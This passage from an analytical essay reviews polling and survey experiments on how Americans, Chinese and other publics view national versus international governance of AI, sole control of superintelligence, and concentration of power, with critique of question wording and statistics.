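Fear of China makes him much less likely to choose a multinational partnership, but even when that fear is strongest, he is about twice as likely to choose one as to choose the US government. A woman born in 1995 or later with a household income below $25,000 who answers 10 to all three questions is instead most likely to choose the US government (38 per cent), followed by "none of the above" (24 per cent) and each partnership (16 per cent). The coefficients have sizeable margins of error, so these figures illustrate the pattern only roughly.

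Sargent and colleagues write in their abstract that many Americans see AI partly as a national competition and still trust international bodies to oversee it. Their data partly support this, since people who rated American leadership as more important were more likely to choose a multinational partnership over "none of the above". But the answer options were ambiguous. A public-private partnership could consist entirely of the US government and American companies, which is close to how the United States already develops military technology. A multinational partnership could consist of the United States, Britain and Japan, and exclude China. Someone who wanted the West to dominate AI could consistently choose either option.

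Sargent and colleagues are also more cautious in the body of the paper than in the abstract, concluding that tensions with China may have to ease before Americans accept governance by institutions outside the United States. Similarly, in Fathom's polling, Americans' narrow preference for international coordination on AGI weakened when the question stated that the United States would give up some control over its own decisions. So the preference for partnerships in RAND's survey shows that many Americans would accept shared management, but not that they would object to American control.

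### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested how people in seven countries weigh national against international rules. In December 2025 the survey company Dynata recruited 14,239 adults from its online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country and quotas for age, gender and education.

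Respondents compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Every proposal had three features, each with two possible versions:

- Its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

Each respondent compared two proposals drawn at random from eight, said which was better and rated both from 1 to 7. Each person made nine comparisons, three each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short passage on the benefits and risks of AI in that field.

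Because of the random draw, proposals that promised safety were no more likely than the others to involve governments or international rules, so if people chose them more often, the promise of safety must be the reason. People chose them about 56 per cent of the time and proposals that promised innovation about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 points. That gap understates the preference, because in three out of seven pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. If *x* is the share who chose safety when the two proposals had different purposes, the gap equals 4/7 × (2*x* − 1), so *x* is about 61 per cent.

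The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were much weaker, at about 3 points each. All three also varied a good deal between countries:

| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over technology firms | International over national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | +22 | +5 | +3 |
| Germany | +21 | +6 | +4 |
| United States | +17 | +3 | 0 |
| South Africa | +14 | −3 | +7 |
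| Brazil | +9 | −3 | +5 |
| India | +3 | +2 | +5 |
| China | +1 | +10 | −4 |

The figures are gaps in percentage points, and a minus sign means respondents preferred the alternative. The gaps for safety in China and India, for governments in India and South Africa, and for international rules in the United States are small enough to be due to chance.

Five publics preferred international rules, Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. None of these preferences was strong. When one proposal had international rules and the other had national rules, South Africans, who favoured international rules most, chose the international proposal about 56 per cent of the time, and Chinese respondents chose the national one about 54 per cent of the time.

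The gap in favour of safety among Chinese respondents was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.072). If they had no preference at all, a gap at least this large would still turn up in about 7 per cent of such surveys, and researchers usually require less than 5 per cent. But the true gap could lie anywhere between about −0.2 and 2.7 points, so a slight preference for safety remains quite possible, and the gap did become significant when Lundgren and Tallberg dropped the survey weights. The data do rule out a preference close to Germany's. Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than any other public that AI needs regulating, so the result doesn't reflect hostility to rules. They were also the most inclined to see AI as an opportunity rather than a risk, and in the whole sample people who thought AI less risky cared less about putting safety first.

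### What a preference for national rules means

Of the seven publics, those in the United States and China, the two countries that could plausibly dominate AI, are least attracted to international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position, as they do in trade and environmental politics. On this view, Brazilians and South Africans want shared rules because they would otherwise live under another country's, while Americans and Chinese people have less to gain. This is plausible, but the two countries differ from the other five in many ways, and seven countries are too few to separate the effect of competitive position from that of size or a general attachment to sovereignty.

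The results for warfare fit the same explanation. Across the seven countries, the preference for international rules was about 5 points for military AI, compared with 2 points for AI in the workplace and in policing. But Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules for military AI, and Americans again had no significant preference.

Respondents had read that national rules were "rules set nationally by each country" and international ones "rules agreed internationally by many countries". Neither arrangement gives one country control of AI for everyone, so these results don't measure how people feel about dominance. Someone in China who expects the United States to write the international rules might choose national ones for fear of American dominance. Someone in Brazil might choose international rules because AI products cross borders, without having thought about dominance.

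The forced choice can also make two compatible preferences look opposed. Most Chinese respondents in the Chicago Council's telephone survey favoured settling more global problems within the United Nations, but they could still want China to make its own rules for policing or the workplace.

### Sole control of superintelligence

Large surveys that ask directly about sole control are hard to find, in the United States or elsewhere. The closest are two informal experiments by a single researcher, with 39 and 40 American participants. Participants rated their agreement with the statement that no single country should have sole control over superintelligent AI, from 1 (strongest disagreement) to 7 (strongest agreement), and both groups averaged above 6. Trust in any single entity with such control averaged about 2. A joint international project instead of a competitive race scored between 5.6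 and 6.1.

The groups were tiny, and nothing suggests they represented Americans in general. If a national sample gave similar answers, that would be the best evidence yet that Americans fear AI dominance by their own country as well as by others, because "no single country" includes the United States.

The researcher tested whether either of two exercises could raise support for cooperation. One group worked through a series of questions about whom they would trust with superintelligence, and most concluded that they would trust nobody. The other group imagined being the US president and deciding, after an AI breakthrough, whether to order a pre-emptive strike on China. Neither exercise made a detectable difference, but this tells us little because support started above 6 on a 7-point scale, so it could rise by less than a point.

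The strike decision is more revealing than the ratings. Ninety per cent of conservatives ordered the strike, against 20 per cent of liberals. If the 40 participants were evenly divided, that is 18 of 20 against 4 of 20. The 70-point gap would have a margin of error of about 22 points, so chance can't explain it, though the sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much. Yet conservatives and liberals were indistinguishable in their support for cooperation. Most conservatives in the group would apparently agree that no country should control superintelligence, but would also go to war to stop China from gaining control of it.

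These positions do not have to conflict, because a person might sincerely object to anyone having sole control and see a strike as the only way to prevent it. But the same principle would give Beijing a reason to strike the United States after an American breakthrough, and nobody asked the participants about that case. Someone who would order the first strike and condemn the second fears only one side's control, however they rated the principle.

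An average above 6 might also reflect a general dislike of monopolies rather than a concern specific to AI. Most people would presumably object just as firmly to a single country having sole control over the world's wheat, satellites or vaccine supply.

The objection is fair, and it makes the question nearly useless for finding out whether people think AI is especially dangerous in one country's hands. It matters less if the aim is to find out whether people object to their own country's dominance, because a person who opposes all monopolies does oppose an American monopoly on AI. The bigger weakness is that people can easily endorse a principle like this without picturing their own government as the one that has to give something up.

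Both problems are easy to fix. A pollster could ask some respondents about sole control of AI and others, chosen at random, about sole control of vaccines or satellites. Any difference between the two groups' answers would be due to AI. To make respondents weigh a trade-off, the pollster could also ask separately about American and Chinese control, with shared control as the stated alternative.

### Concentration of power as a reason not to build

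The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey had a much larger sample but addressed the issue indirectly. The polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled human experts across many tasks, and "superhuman" AI, which far exceeds the best people at virtually all mental work. They then judged whether various benefits were good reasons to develop each kind and whether various risks were good reasons not to.

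| Consideration | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Competing with other countries: good reason to develop | 60% | 59% |
| Concentration of power: good reason not to develop | 63% | 65% |

Nearly two-thirds saw concentrated power as a reason to hold back, and almost as many saw competition with other countries as a reason to go ahead. By the overlap formula, at least 23 per cent of Americans must have given both reasons for expert-level AI (63 + 60 − 100), and at least 24 per cent for superhuman AI. These people want their country to compete but are uneasy about anyone winning outright, as we would expect of people who favour an American lead but not American dominance.

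The question wording limits what these results show about control by any single country. The risk described for superhuman AI was concentration of power "in whoever creates technology", which could mean a government or a company of any nationality. But respondents had just read that companies including Meta and OpenAI intended to build such systems, so many were probably thinking of Silicon Valley. The risk described for expert-level AI was concentration of both power and wealth, so some people may have objected mainly to billionaires.

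Very different risks also received similar ratings. For superhuman AI, concentration of power got 65 per cent, human extinction 66 per cent and a transformation of human society and values 61 per cent, which suggests that many respondents were expressing general unease. People who knew more about what AI can do rated the arguments on both sides more highly. Of those with high scores on a knowledge test, 75 per cent counted concentration of power as a reason not to build superhuman AI, against 48 per cent of those with low scores. Competition with other countries was a reason to build it for 65 per cent of high scorers and 53 per cent of low scorers.

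The survey also covered who should decide whether and how to develop such systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the results, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), international scientific organisations came first and national government agencies a very close second. International and independent scientific organisations together had the support of about half of adults. Technology companies came fourth.

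The word "scientific" in the top answer may have attracted as many people as "international" did, since independent scientific organisations came third, so the result is not clear evidence of support for international control. The top answer's near tie with national agencies matters more. A large minority of Americans were content to let their own government decide, and moderately knowledgeable respondents put national agencies first for superhuman AI.

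The Future of Life Institute's later polling is about companies. Its *New Poll* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 1,004 likely voters chose between opposing statements on the concentration of power. Of these, 69 per cent wanted to prevent AI monopolies and share the benefits broadly, while 16 per cent thought concentration was natural and that policy should not punish size. The margin is unsurprising because the first statement combines two appealing aims and the second reads like corporate lobbying. A March 2025 YouGov poll, which the institute cites in its summary, asked a less one-sided question and found that 74 per cent of adults were concerned that AI could concentrate power in technology companies.

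So Americans dislike concentrated power over AI when a company holds it, and probably when the holder is unnamed. None of these questions shows whether they dislike it when the United States holds it.

### Whether publics and governments diverge

Researchers disagree about whether governments' AI policies match what their citizens want. RAND concluded in a 2025 report that public opinion and policy in the United States were in sync, at least for now, and answered "a resounding yes" when asking whether Americans share the White House's view of AI as a contest the country must win. Lundgren and Tallberg write that AI governance is "systematically misaligned with citizen demand", most of all in the United States.

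They were measuring different things. RAND compared the government's goal, an American lead, with the answers to its two leadership questions. Lundgren and Tallberg compared governments' methods with the regulation people chose. They describe the American approach as one that favours innovation, relies on companies to regulate themselves and keeps decisions national. Their results for the separate features imply how often respondents in each country would choose a given proposal over a random alternative:

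| Purpose, rule-maker and level | Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation, technology firms, national | 40% | 46% |
| Safety, technology firms, national | 57% | 47% |
| Innovation, governments, national | 43% | 57% |
| Safety, governments, national | 60% | 58% |
| Safety, governments, international | 60% | 54% |

The top row shows the American approach, as Lundgren and Tallberg characterise it. Changing its purpose from innovation to safety would raise its support by 17 points, and moving the task from firms to governments would add about 3 more. Making the rules international would add almost nothing. In this experiment, Americans disagree with their government about how cautious to be, but not about sharing authority with other countries.

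The case that AI policy is out of line with public opinion is weaker still in China. Chinese respondents liked government-made national rules best and barely cared whether the purpose was safety or innovation, so by this measure Beijing's approach at home suits its public very well. Lundgren and Tallberg describe the Chinese model as state-led and national, with a mixture of rapid innovation and risk management. They say it departs from what citizens want on the level of regulation and to some extent on its purpose, which is true of the average across seven countries. Beijing's domestic approach fits less well with Xi's call for a global framework on AI, though a government can want both.

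RAND's claim that Americans are in sync with their government on AI and Lundgren and Tallberg's claim that they are misaligned can both be true, because people can share the government's goal and reject its method. In Gallup's 2025 poll, 85 per cent of Americans thought a global competition for the most advanced AI was already under way, and most wanted their country to be ahead without giving up safety rules.

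Each claim is also stronger than its evidence. RAND reached its "resounding yes" by counting every score of 6 or higher as agreement, asking questions that mentioned no cost, and treating a wish for leadership as a wish for dominance.

The proposals in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment did not mention the risk of falling behind another country, although Washington defends its light regulation of AI by arguing that China will otherwise overtake the United States. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, a reminder about China shrank the margin for limits. Americans might therefore still have preferred safety if the proposals had included that risk, but probably not by as much. The experiment also dates from December 2025, before Washington and Beijing opened talks on AI, so the policies it compares with public opinion have since moved a little towards coordination.

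Social position may explain part of the gap between governments and voters over safety. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 respondents who had high education, a high income and a managerial or professional job with 6,446 who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points smaller. Officials and company executives mostly belong to that group, so a government could be less cautious than its voters even without lobbying. The comparison is exploratory because the researchers did not plan it in advance. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether rules should be national or international.

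Fathom offers a third reading, that Americans want both rules and "American dominance", and give up some of the rules when the two conflict. Its results are better evidence that Americans would give up some rules than that they want dominance. Respondents were reluctant to give up control over their own country's AI, which a country can keep without dictating anything to others. Chinese respondents who preferred national rules were protecting the same kind of control. Officials in both capitals defend national control too, but the American government also seeks dominance over the field, and pollsters have yet to ask either public whether it wants such dominance.
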